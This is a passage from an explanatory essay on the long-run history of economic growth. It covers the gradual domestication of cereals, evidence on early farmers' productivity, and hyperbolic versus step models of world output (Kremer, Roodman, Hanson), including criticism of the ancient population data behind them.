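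Dorian Fuller and his colleagues tracked both traits across many sites. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* reports their finding that the changes in wheat and barley in southwest Asia took 3,000 to 4,000 years, beginning in the tenth millennium BCE. The changes in rice in China also took millennia. The two traits changed at different times. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* dates the first larger grains to 9700–8700 BCE, but non-shattering ears became the majority only in 7500–6300 BCE.

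A simple calculation shows how weak the pressure on the plants must have been. Suppose that non-shattering plants leave slightly more descendants each year, by a fraction s. The ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants then grows by that fraction every year, and the time it takes for the non-shattering share to rise from 1% to 99% is about

9.2 / s years.

If the change took 3,500 years, the selective advantage, s, was only about 0.26%. Deliberate selection by farmers could have been far stronger. In a 1990 experimental study, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies concluded that people could fully domesticate a wild cereal in well under ten human generations, or perhaps 250 years. Domestication in 250 years would require an advantage of 3.7%.

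Biologists compare crops by converting the change in grain size into haldanes, the number of standard deviations by which a trait changes per generation. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* calculates that rye in Europe, where it began as a weed in other crops, became 29% broader in 500 to 1,000 years. Its lower estimate for rye is 0.0022 haldanes, or about 1.7 standard deviations in 750 years, since cereals have one generation a year. That is still about double the rate for wheat and barley, so domestication could evidently go faster than it did in southwest Asia.

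Critics question whether the southwest Asian record shows slow evolution. *When half is more than the whole* warns against simple readings of the shares of shattering and non-shattering ears. People who grew domesticated wheat may also have gathered wild wheat nearby, and fragments of both could end up in the same hearth. A site with half of each might reflect a mixed food supply rather than a half-domesticated crop. This objection makes the exact length of the process doubtful, but gathering seems unlikely to explain a rise in the non-shattering share that continued for millennia across the whole region.

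People used cereals even earlier, and large quantities have been found at Ohalo II, a camp in Israel from about 23,000 years ago. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes people who cut wild cereals with sickles, though this was only one of several ways they gathered food. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition* interprets the whole sequence as a series of small steps that each gave people a little more control over their plants, with no single moment when someone invented farming.

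Human societies need not have changed at the same speed as the plants they domesticated, though. A village could live mainly on cereals whose ears still shattered, as those of wild cereals do. When farmers later carried domesticated crops into Europe, the people already there could adopt in a generation what had taken millennia to develop.

### Whether farmers lived better

If farming produced more food for less effort, that would be enough to explain why people adopted it. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) tested whether it did by comparing how many calories foragers and farmers obtained from an hour of work. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers who had only hand tools and plenty of land.

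The difficulty is to count all the farmers' work. Bowles's measure is

K f c μ / [H (p + s(1 + δd))].

Here K is the harvest in kilograms, f the fraction that people can eat, c the calories in a kilogram and H the hours worked in the field. For each of those hours, people spend p hours husking and grinding. The factor s allows for the extra grain farmers must grow to replace seed and storage losses. The term 1 + δd accounts for the wait for the harvest, where d is the wait in years and δ is a yearly discount rate. The factor μ lowers the yield to allow for the risk of a bad year.

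Suppose an hour in the field yields a kilogram of grain, of which people can eat three-quarters, at 3,500 calories a kilogram. The apparent return is 2,625 calories an hour. If processing takes as long as the field work and s is 1.25, the true return is 2,625 / 2.25, or about 1,170 calories an hour, before any allowance for risk or delay.

Bowles found average returns of 1,041 calories an hour for cultivated cereals and 1,662 for wild foods, a ratio of 0.63. At these rates, a person who eats 2,500 calories a day needs about two and a half hours of farm work or one and a half hours of foraging. Adjusting for risk and delay lowered the ratio to 0.58.

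Most of the likely errors overstate the productivity of early farming relative to foraging. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers had, and English grain yields per seed rose at least fourfold in seven centuries. Recent foragers live mostly on poor land because farmers took the rest. However, the first farmers had more land per person than recent farmers, which would have raised their returns, so Bowles increased all the farm returns by 8%. The sample is small and the forager figures vary widely. In one statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 0.5%, but in another, which compared the averages, it was nearly 8%. The data are therefore good evidence that early farming was no more productive per hour than foraging, and weaker evidence that it was much less productive.

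Bowles explains why foragers might still have planted something. Someone who starts a small plot gives up only the least rewarding part of foraging, so a little farming can be worthwhile even when full-time farming is not. *Spread of the cycles* adds that foraging yields less per hour as the population becomes denser, while returns from farming stay steady as long as land is plentiful. In that account, people could also go back to foraging, and some did. Bowles looks to farming's social effects to explain how it became the main source of food. Settled mothers could raise more children, and farming groups, which had stores and herds to defend, may have become better at war.

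Skeletons provide similar evidence on living standards. Bone length shows how tall people grew, and marks on bones and teeth can record hunger or disease. In many regions the first farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. As Bowles noted in New Scientist (2011), this doesn't prove that they produced less food, since living close to one another and to their animals would also have spread disease. Lesions are also an imperfect measure of health, because an illness marks the bones only if the person survives it for some time. A skeleton with lesions may therefore belong to someone hardier than a neighbour who died before any formed.

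All this agrees with the Malthusian model of Ashraf and Galor, in which better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Bowles's results go further and suggest that output per hour may not have risen even when farming began. Farmland fed more people per acre than wild land, but those people may have worked longer for a worse diet.

### House sizes as a measure of income

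House sizes are the closest thing archaeologists have to an income series. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* reports, based on comparisons with modern property data, that differences in floor area between preindustrial households are proportional to differences in income. Archaeologists can measure floor area at thousands of sites, and Kohler, Green and Ortman (2026) use these measurements in *Kuznets at -7000* to study economic growth and inequality together.

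Comparing average house size at two dates gives a growth rate. If the average rises from 50 to 75 square metres over a thousand years, it has grown by 0.04% a year. Larger settlements may have larger houses, so a change in which sites survive could look like growth. *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* deals with this by estimating the expected house size in a one-hectare settlement for each period, then testing whether this size changes between periods.

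Floor area is a better measure of inequality than of growth. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* notes that house size also depends on how many people lived inside and whether they kept animals there. Neighbours in one village usually shared such customs, so comparisons between their houses are fairly reliable, but customs can change over a thousand years. If families and houses both grew by half in that time, house sizes would suggest growth of 0.04% a year even though floor area per person had not changed. House sizes can therefore supplement the evidence on farmers' living standards, but they can't yet establish a growth rate for income per person across the transition.

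### Sudden in one place, slow across a continent

How abrupt the spread of farming looks depends mainly on the area measured. In southern Japan, population growth changed considerably about a hundred years after the first signs of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. People living there could reasonably have called that a revolution. But farming took about 4,000 years to spread from southwest Asia across Europe.

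This delay makes total population rise gradually even if each region grows quickly. In a hypothetical continent with many regions of equal size, each region's population triples in the 300 years after farming arrives, growing 0.37% a year. If farming reaches the regions one after another over 4,000 years, the continent's population takes 4,300 years to triple, growing 0.026% a year on average. The world total would be smoother still, because farming began independently in many regions, several thousand years apart.

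Childe was therefore probably right about many individual regions, where population growth sped up within a few centuries of the first farmers. He was wrong if he expected it to speed up everywhere at once. The evidence on how people developed crops favors the gradual view, at least in southwest Asia and China, and that view also describes the continental population totals more accurately. Neither view fits the population busts, which often reversed part of the increase even where farming had arrived suddenly.

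## Hyperbolic growth curves fitted to world population and output

World population and output rose gradually even as farming transformed one region after another. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted a single smooth curve to these totals, in some cases going back a million years. Growth on this curve speeds up as the world economy gets larger, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like minor departures from a long trend. If the curve is right, much of the acceleration usually credited to farming and industry came from the economy's growing size, but the curve also reaches infinity in the twenty-first century.

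### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let y be the world's population or its output. The simplest version of the model is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as y gets larger, which economists call hyperbolic growth.

The yearly increase in y is its growth rate times y, so dy/dt = s y^(1+B). Starting from a value y₀, the solution is

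y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B).

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily to zero, and at that moment y becomes infinite. Since the growth rate at the start is g = s y₀^B, the time left until then is

1 / (B × g).

An economy growing by 1% a year reaches infinity in 100 years if B is 1, and in 200 years if B is 0.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found values of B between about 0.5 and 0.75 for world output.

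It may seem odd that infinitely many doublings can fit into a limited time. A value of 0.55, estimated by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, shows how this works. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 0.68 times as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On the curve, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9 years, then 6, and so on. All the later doublings together would take

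19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years,

which puts infinity in 2060.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper by three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. *Doomsday* argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural hazards better and grow faster.

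They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 implies that B is almost exactly 1, so that the growth rate is proportional to population. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. It reached infinity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population figures of his own time, and Charlemagne to within 300.

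The exact date was a joke, but their purpose was partly serious. They wanted governments to hold population steady, which they thought required cutting the birth rate by about half.

The date has now passed, and world population is a little over 8 billion. The table compares the formula's values with the population figures in Roodman's data, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
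| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

For three decades, the formula underestimated world population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. A forecaster who checked only the level of population would have missed the slowdown for 25 years. By 2019 the formula required population to double in about four years, which is biologically impossible.

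### Kremer's explanation: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors had little economic theory behind their equation. The economist Michael Kremer supplied some. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, began with a Malthusian economy much like Ashraf and Galor's. Output is A p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is between 0 and 1. Since income per person always returns to the same level,

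population growth = technology growth / (1 − α).

Kremer then assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. A larger population has more inventors, and an invention costs no more to make if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. Technology therefore grows at a rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

population growth = g p / (1 − α),

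which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. More people produce more ideas, which allow the world to feed still more people. If technology instead improved at a pace unrelated to population, population growth would also be unrelated to population size.

To test this, Kremer compared average yearly population growth with starting population in 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990. He found that each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.524 percentage points faster (standard error 0.026), and that growth at zero population was close to zero, as the model predicts. Giving more weight to longer periods barely changed the slope, to 0.504. With three other sets of population estimates, the slope ranged from 0.50 to 0.82. When he estimated B instead of assuming that it was 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

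Random errors in the population figures are unlikely to have created this result. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth in the next period will look too fast. Such errors would make small populations appear to grow quickly, whereas Kremer found that they grew slowly. A more serious problem is that many other things changed over the same million years. Kremer acknowledged that a variable that grew exponentially with time could replace population in his regression. Researchers have only one world history to study, and they cannot tell from it whether growth sped up because there were more people.

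Kremer therefore looked for regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster.

| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
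|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions' technology would rank in order of their size, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

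These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if each billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to growth, more than six times Kremer's main estimate. With that value, it predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the density in the table. Kremer suggested that the starting population might have been larger than he assumed, and that treating sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World was questionable. The comparison is reasonable evidence that larger populations made faster progress, but it gives little idea of how much faster.

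### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product (GWP), the world's inflation-adjusted GDP. He released the study in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

His main change was to build chance into the growth process. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between the curve and the data as errors. But when growth depends on size, a shock also changes the growth that follows it. Suppose a plague destroys 30% of output. If B is 0.55, the growth rate then falls to 0.7^0.55, or 82%, of its previous level, and the time left until output becomes infinite grows by 22%, or about 150 years if 700 were left. In an exponentially growing economy, the same plague would lower output but leave the growth rate unchanged.

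Kremer's method has a related flaw. He added a separate random error to growth in each period. If his equation is correct for five-year periods, it cannot also be correct for ten-year periods, because unusually high growth in the first five years leaves more people, who then raise growth in the next five. This matters because the gaps between historical estimates are uneven. In Roodman's data, the first two estimates are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

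Roodman avoided this by using a branch of mathematics that economists apply to share prices, in which shocks arrive at every instant. His equation is

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first term represents hyperbolic growth. The second, δY, allows for steady losses such as depreciation. In the last term, dW is a random shock and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks partly because it made the equation solvable, so history may have been more or less erratic than the model implies. In a test on simulated histories for which he knew the true B, his estimates varied much less than those from Kremer's method, with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.136. But he had generated the histories with his own equation, which favoured his method.

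Roodman preferred to start the data in 10,000 BCE, with output estimated at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and to use one observation per decade after 1950. From these data he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and could confidently reject exponential growth. In simulated histories that began with the output of 10,000 BCE, the timing of the take-off varied by thousands of years. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one simulation and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

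Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model puts the probability that output never reaches infinity at about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinity possible rather than inevitable. The median date for reaching it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, but that range assumes the equation is correct. When Roodman changed which observations he used, the median moved to between 2041 and 2073.

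The median is earlier than the 2060 of the simple calculation because the fitted curve implies faster growth than the world economy actually had. At the 2019 level of output, it implies growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. The forecast also has a poor record. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median predicted date of infinite output was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

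The model works much less well for output per person. It estimates B at 1.7 because this series was nearly flat for so long and then rose so suddenly. Most of its simulated histories reach infinity before 6000 BCE. Roodman had expected some difficulty, since output per person depends on both output and population, while his equation has only one variable. The case for a smooth acceleration therefore applies to total output and population, and does not show that living standards rose smoothly.

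### The two revolutions as waves

Roodman plotted world output against the years remaining until 2047, using logarithmic scales for both. The hyperbolic curve is a straight line on these scales, and the data lie close to it. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as what Roodman calls "gentle ripples" on a long-term climb.

The revolutions look so gentle on Roodman's graph partly because of its scales. The years from 1760 to 1850 take up less than 1% of an ordinary time axis that starts in 10,000 BCE, but about 6% of Roodman's. Stretching recent centuries makes any rise within them look less steep.

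Departures from the curve are easier to see in growth rates. The next table shows the output growth rate implied by Roodman's fitted values for each period, given the size of the economy about midway through it. The last column shows the growth rate in his data.

| Period | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| 4000–2000 BCE | 0.035% | 0.070% |
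| 1–1000 CE | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.48% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.64% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.92% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1980 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 1980–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 6.1% | 3.7% |

Actual growth was often half or double the rate on the curve. These deviations are small only compared with the total rise in the growth rate, which was several hundredfold. Between 1500–1700 and 1870–1913, the growth rate rose about 11-fold. The larger size of the economy accounts for an increase of about 2.5-fold. The rest came from growth moving from well below the curve to well above it, so the curve explains less than half of the acceleration, even on a logarithmic scale. The first rows suggest something similar for farming, but ancient population figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

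Roodman's own test also points to a break. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. One result could be luck, but output was again above the 90th percentile when he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, using all the data before each date. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The result for 1820 depends on leaving out later data, because growth from 1700 to 1820 was close to the curve fitted to the whole period.

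Kremer's results were less clear. He found no significant break at 1800 in his full sample, but found one when he ended the sample in 1960. He thought it plausible that people had become more productive at research around 1800.

The curve therefore changes what counts as a large transition. If constant growth is the baseline, the whole elevenfold acceleration after 1700 needs a special explanation, whereas if hyperbolic growth is the baseline, only the departure from the curve does. Robin Hanson's rival model instead divides history into separate growth modes.

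### The slowdown since 1960

World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and 3.6% a year in the 2010s. On Roodman's curve, annual growth rises from about 2% in 1960 to 7% in 2019. Actual growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s but did not fall below the curve's rate until about 1980.

Falling fertility is the most obvious cause of the slowdown in output growth. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Slower population growth directly accounts for a little over half of the fall in output growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. It may also reduce output growth indirectly, because a population that grows more slowly adds fewer inventors.

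Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model. Population cannot grow arbitrarily fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, richer parents have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. In the model, population growth therefore speeds up for most of history and eventually slows down, without famine or environmental collapse.

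The effect on technology depends on whether ideas get harder to find. In a version of the model that Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, each discovery adds proportionally less to technology than the one before. Technology can then keep growing at a steady rate only if population also keeps growing. In Kremer's illustrative example, population growth of 1% a year supports productivity growth of 2%. If population growth halved, productivity growth would eventually halve too.

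Roodman doubts that this explains everything. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. The American figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Americans also use inventions from other countries. Kremer made the same point about Belgium, which is rich although it did not invent most of the technology it uses. World population growth is more relevant, and it began to slow only in the late 1960s.

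Growth has fallen below the curve before and recovered. In the first millennium CE, output grew at about a quarter of the rate the curve implies, a larger shortfall than today's. But Kremer argued that earlier slowdowns were caused by wars, epidemics and the fall of empires, whereas population growth has slowed recently because people are richer. There is no reason to expect this cause to be temporary, as the earlier ones were.

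AI Impacts notes that if growth depended on human population, the world economy could hardly double in much less than 10 to 20 years unless fertility changed radically. Machines that could do human work might remove this limit, since people could build them much faster than they raise children. The hyperbolic trend might then resume, but the historical data contain no example of growth driven this way.

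### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume, though he does not believe that output will become infinite. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, growth settles at a steady rate because the model assumes that technology improves at a steady rate. Roodman found that if output can be reinvested in every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs.

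In his simplified example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four inputs, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and machines and each combination of them is twice as productive. The economy then has four times as much output to invest, so each input grows by four units in the next generation, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The percentage growth rate therefore increases even though the economy invests the same share of its output.

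Output in such a model can also collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added slowly renewing natural resources that production uses up. The resources brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the take-off then exhausted them and output fell to zero. He called this scenario unrealistic, since people would probably change their behaviour as resources ran out. New inventions also take time to spread, which would keep output finite even in a boom.

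He concluded that either an explosion or an implosion is possible, and that AI is the most plausible route to an explosion. This is easier to defend than a date of 2047 but much harder to test, because rapid growth and collapse would both fit it, and a few more decades of steady growth could count as another temporary pause.

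## One accelerating trend or separate steps: the rival model and the quality of the data

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the history of world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In his model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the times when a faster mode took over, rather than fluctuations around one accelerating trend. Both models depend on estimates of the ancient world's population, many of which are guesses, and the data from before about 1500 may be too poor to show which model is right.

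### Output as a sum of exponentials

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, most of them De Long's. In his simplest model, output is a sum of terms that each double at a fixed interval:

Y(t) = c₁ 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each c sets that term's initial size. Like the modern sector in Mokyr's example, a fast-growing term can make no visible difference at first, here for thousands of years, and later dominate the total.

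Hanson also tried a version in which the speed of each transition can vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. The table shows the doubling times he obtained and the date when each mode became the largest.

| Mode | Plain sum | Adjustable transitions |
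|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BCE | 909 years, from 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years, from 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thought the model included it only because a plain sum would otherwise switch from farming to industry too quickly. In the adjustable version, *a* was 2.4 for the transition to farming but only 0.094 for the transition to industry. Even a model made of separate steps therefore fits the record only if the industrial revolution was gradual, as the British national accounts also suggest.

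Hanson's two versions had average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But Hanson's versions should fit better, because each has eight adjustable numbers while a simple hyperbola has three. That hyperbola also reached infinity in 2004, just after the data ended.

The growth rates at both ends of the series are doubtful. For the hunting mode, Hanson relied partly on Kenneth Weiss's estimate that half a million people were alive at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that Weiss's own figures for inhabited area and density, 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, imply a population of 9.65 million. That is more people than were alive when farming began, so the hunting mode would have had no growth. Roodman instead used older guesses by Edward Deevey, which imply a doubling time of about 200,000 years. This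 is close to Hanson's figure, but Deevey's guesses are no better supported than Weiss's estimate.

De Long quadrupled total growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly. He made no such allowance for earlier centuries, although goods improved then too, so the series exaggerates the contrast between the industrial and farming eras.

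### Extrapolating the next mode

Hanson assumed that a future transition would resemble past ones. In the adjustable version, industry doubles output 144 times as fast as farming did. Another step of that size would give a doubling time of

6.3 years / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks.

Growth sped up 246-fold from hunting to farming. If the next speedup were the same size, the economy would double every 1.3 weeks. For a third case, Hanson went back to animals before humans, whose maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years. If the next speedup matched the one from that rate to hunting, the economy would double every 2.1 weeks.

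Hanson called the result "remarkably precise", but it comes from three ratios, one of which compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. The plain sum fits the data almost as well and gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The estimate also changed as he revised the work. Hanson (1998), in a June message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he expected it to be "measured in days, not years".

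The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with brain size gives 2072, and a different way of counting each mode's growth gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The adjustable version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. It has also done poorly since 2000. In that version, two modes are equal in size in 2020, so the world economy should then have been growing at about the average of their rates, or nearly 6% a year. It actually grew by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, or about 4.4% with De Long's allowance for better goods.

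In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson cited signs that stone-tipped spears and large settlements appeared much earlier than archaeologists had thought. He took these as support for his prediction that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. The evidence only weakly supports his model in particular, because a single accelerating curve would also produce a gradual build-up.

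### Where the ancient population figures come from

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether the data from before the industrial revolution show any steady acceleration. He challenged Kremer's claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy since the start of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

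Kremer's main source for the years since 10,000 BCE was the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and Richard Jones. The atlas gives population figures for every country or region, often back to 400 BCE. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at the population figures in their *Atlas of World Population History*. For Burma, they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from the late nineteenth century, yet they gave figures for more than two thousand years. They made Afghanistan's population half of Iran's in every year before 1900, and Kenya's identical to Uganda's until 1800. For 35% of countries, they assumed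 the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

Rounding adds further error. McEvedy and Jones put Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39%. They rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and larger ones to the nearest 250,000, so the rise in their unrounded figures could have been anywhere from about a fifth to about three-fifths. Rounding matters little for the world total, but errors that many countries share do not cancel out in that total.

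A more basic problem is circularity. Where McEvedy and Jones had no records, they often judged what kind of economy a place had and gave it the population they thought such an economy could support. An economist who then uses population as a measure of economic success will partly recover their assumptions. Guinnane's criticism also applies to Ashraf and Galor, who used the atlas to show that regions with an earlier start in farming had denser populations. If McEvedy and Jones assumed that established farming regions were densely settled, their assumption produced some of that association.

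Later sources don't independently confirm the atlas's figures. Maddison relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500, though he revised 23% of its figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. He preferred its African estimates to older ones because its compilers had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is largely because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

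Guinnane also showed that such errors can change a published result. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian had used the atlas to argue that the potato raised population growth in the Old World. For about three-quarters of their African observations, they had divided a regional total among countries, so every country in a region grew at the same rate in the data. Without those countries, the main estimate he re-examined was no longer statistically significant.

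### What a 1.5-fold error does

The estimate for 1 CE matters most, because that year ends one long period and begins another. Suppose world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, roughly as in Kremer's data. The middle row of the table uses his figure of 170 million for 1 CE, and the other rows use that figure divided or multiplied by 1.5.

| Population in 1 CE | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Yearly growth, 1–1500 CE | Later rate divided by earlier |
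|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 |
| 170 million | 0.038% | 0.061% | 1.6 |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 |

The same error changes the earlier growth rate by only 0.004 percentage points, because it is spread over 10,000 years, but the later one by 0.027 points. With a population of about 230 million that year, the acceleration disappears. HYDE, a database of past population and land use, gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for that year, so an error this large is entirely possible.

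McEvedy and Jones chose their population figure for 1 CE partly to fit the trend they expected. Guinnane quotes their explanation that a total 100 million below that of the year 1000 "fits better" on an exponentially rising curve. Had they assumed no growth in the first millennium, the total for 1 CE would have been about 270 million, and growth would have appeared to slow after that. Part of the acceleration in Kremer's data may therefore come from the curve they expected.

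Roodman checked how errors in the data would affect his estimate of B, the exponent that determines how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Cutting the output figures by nearly two-thirds in 10,000 BCE, by about half in 1 CE and by less in later years lowered B from 0.55 to 0.49. Raising them by the same factors increased it to 0.62. This suggests that errors in one direction change the estimate fairly little, but the check does not cover the case in the table, where a single figure is wrong.

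### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to the old population data, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750, though it was significantly below 1. Its confidence interval from the data up to 1700 was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

Giving longer periods more weight made B significantly positive for most of the record. But this result depended mainly on one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning. Without it, B was again not clearly above zero until around the industrial revolution.

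A regression on the full record can't distinguish one accelerating trend from separate steps, because any lasting rise in growth produces a positive B. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Growth there jumps once and never accelerates continuously, but the fitted B would still be significantly above zero.

He also looked at newer population estimates from radiocarbon dates. In most of the graphs, population grew in a short burst and then levelled off or fell. Archaeologists often linked the burst to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around each burst, population often grew as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from 1 to 1500 CE. He read these results from published graphs and summary figures without testing them statistically, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that the dates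 were useless for this question.

His other reasons came from economic history. During the industrial revolution, Britain produced a very large share of the important inventions, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people and a similar level of development, made little technical progress. This is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on the number of potential inventors. Farming economies had also grown largely through new crops and newly cleared land and drawn almost all their energy from plants and animals, until coal and deliberate research removed those limits.

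The argument about Britain weakens the idea that each country's growth depends on its own population more than it weakens a curve for the whole world, because a world trend doesn't determine where an invention will appear. But Garfinkel's evidence does show that the poor data from before 1700 are compatible with a single transition lasting perhaps a few centuries.

### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

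Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He objected that the step model, a series of three exponentials, has about twice as many parameters as Roodman's model, so it should fit the data much better before anyone prefers it. He also doubted that people would consider the step model if they did not already think of farming and industry as revolutions, and that impression comes from the same kind of guesswork as the data Garfinkel rejected.

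His second objection was that three exponentials fit the years after 1500 very badly. In Roodman's data, the growth rate rose in several stages between 1500 and 1913, and a direct switch from one steady rate to another would not produce so many intermediate rates. Hanson had dealt with this by adding a fourth term or slowing the transition.

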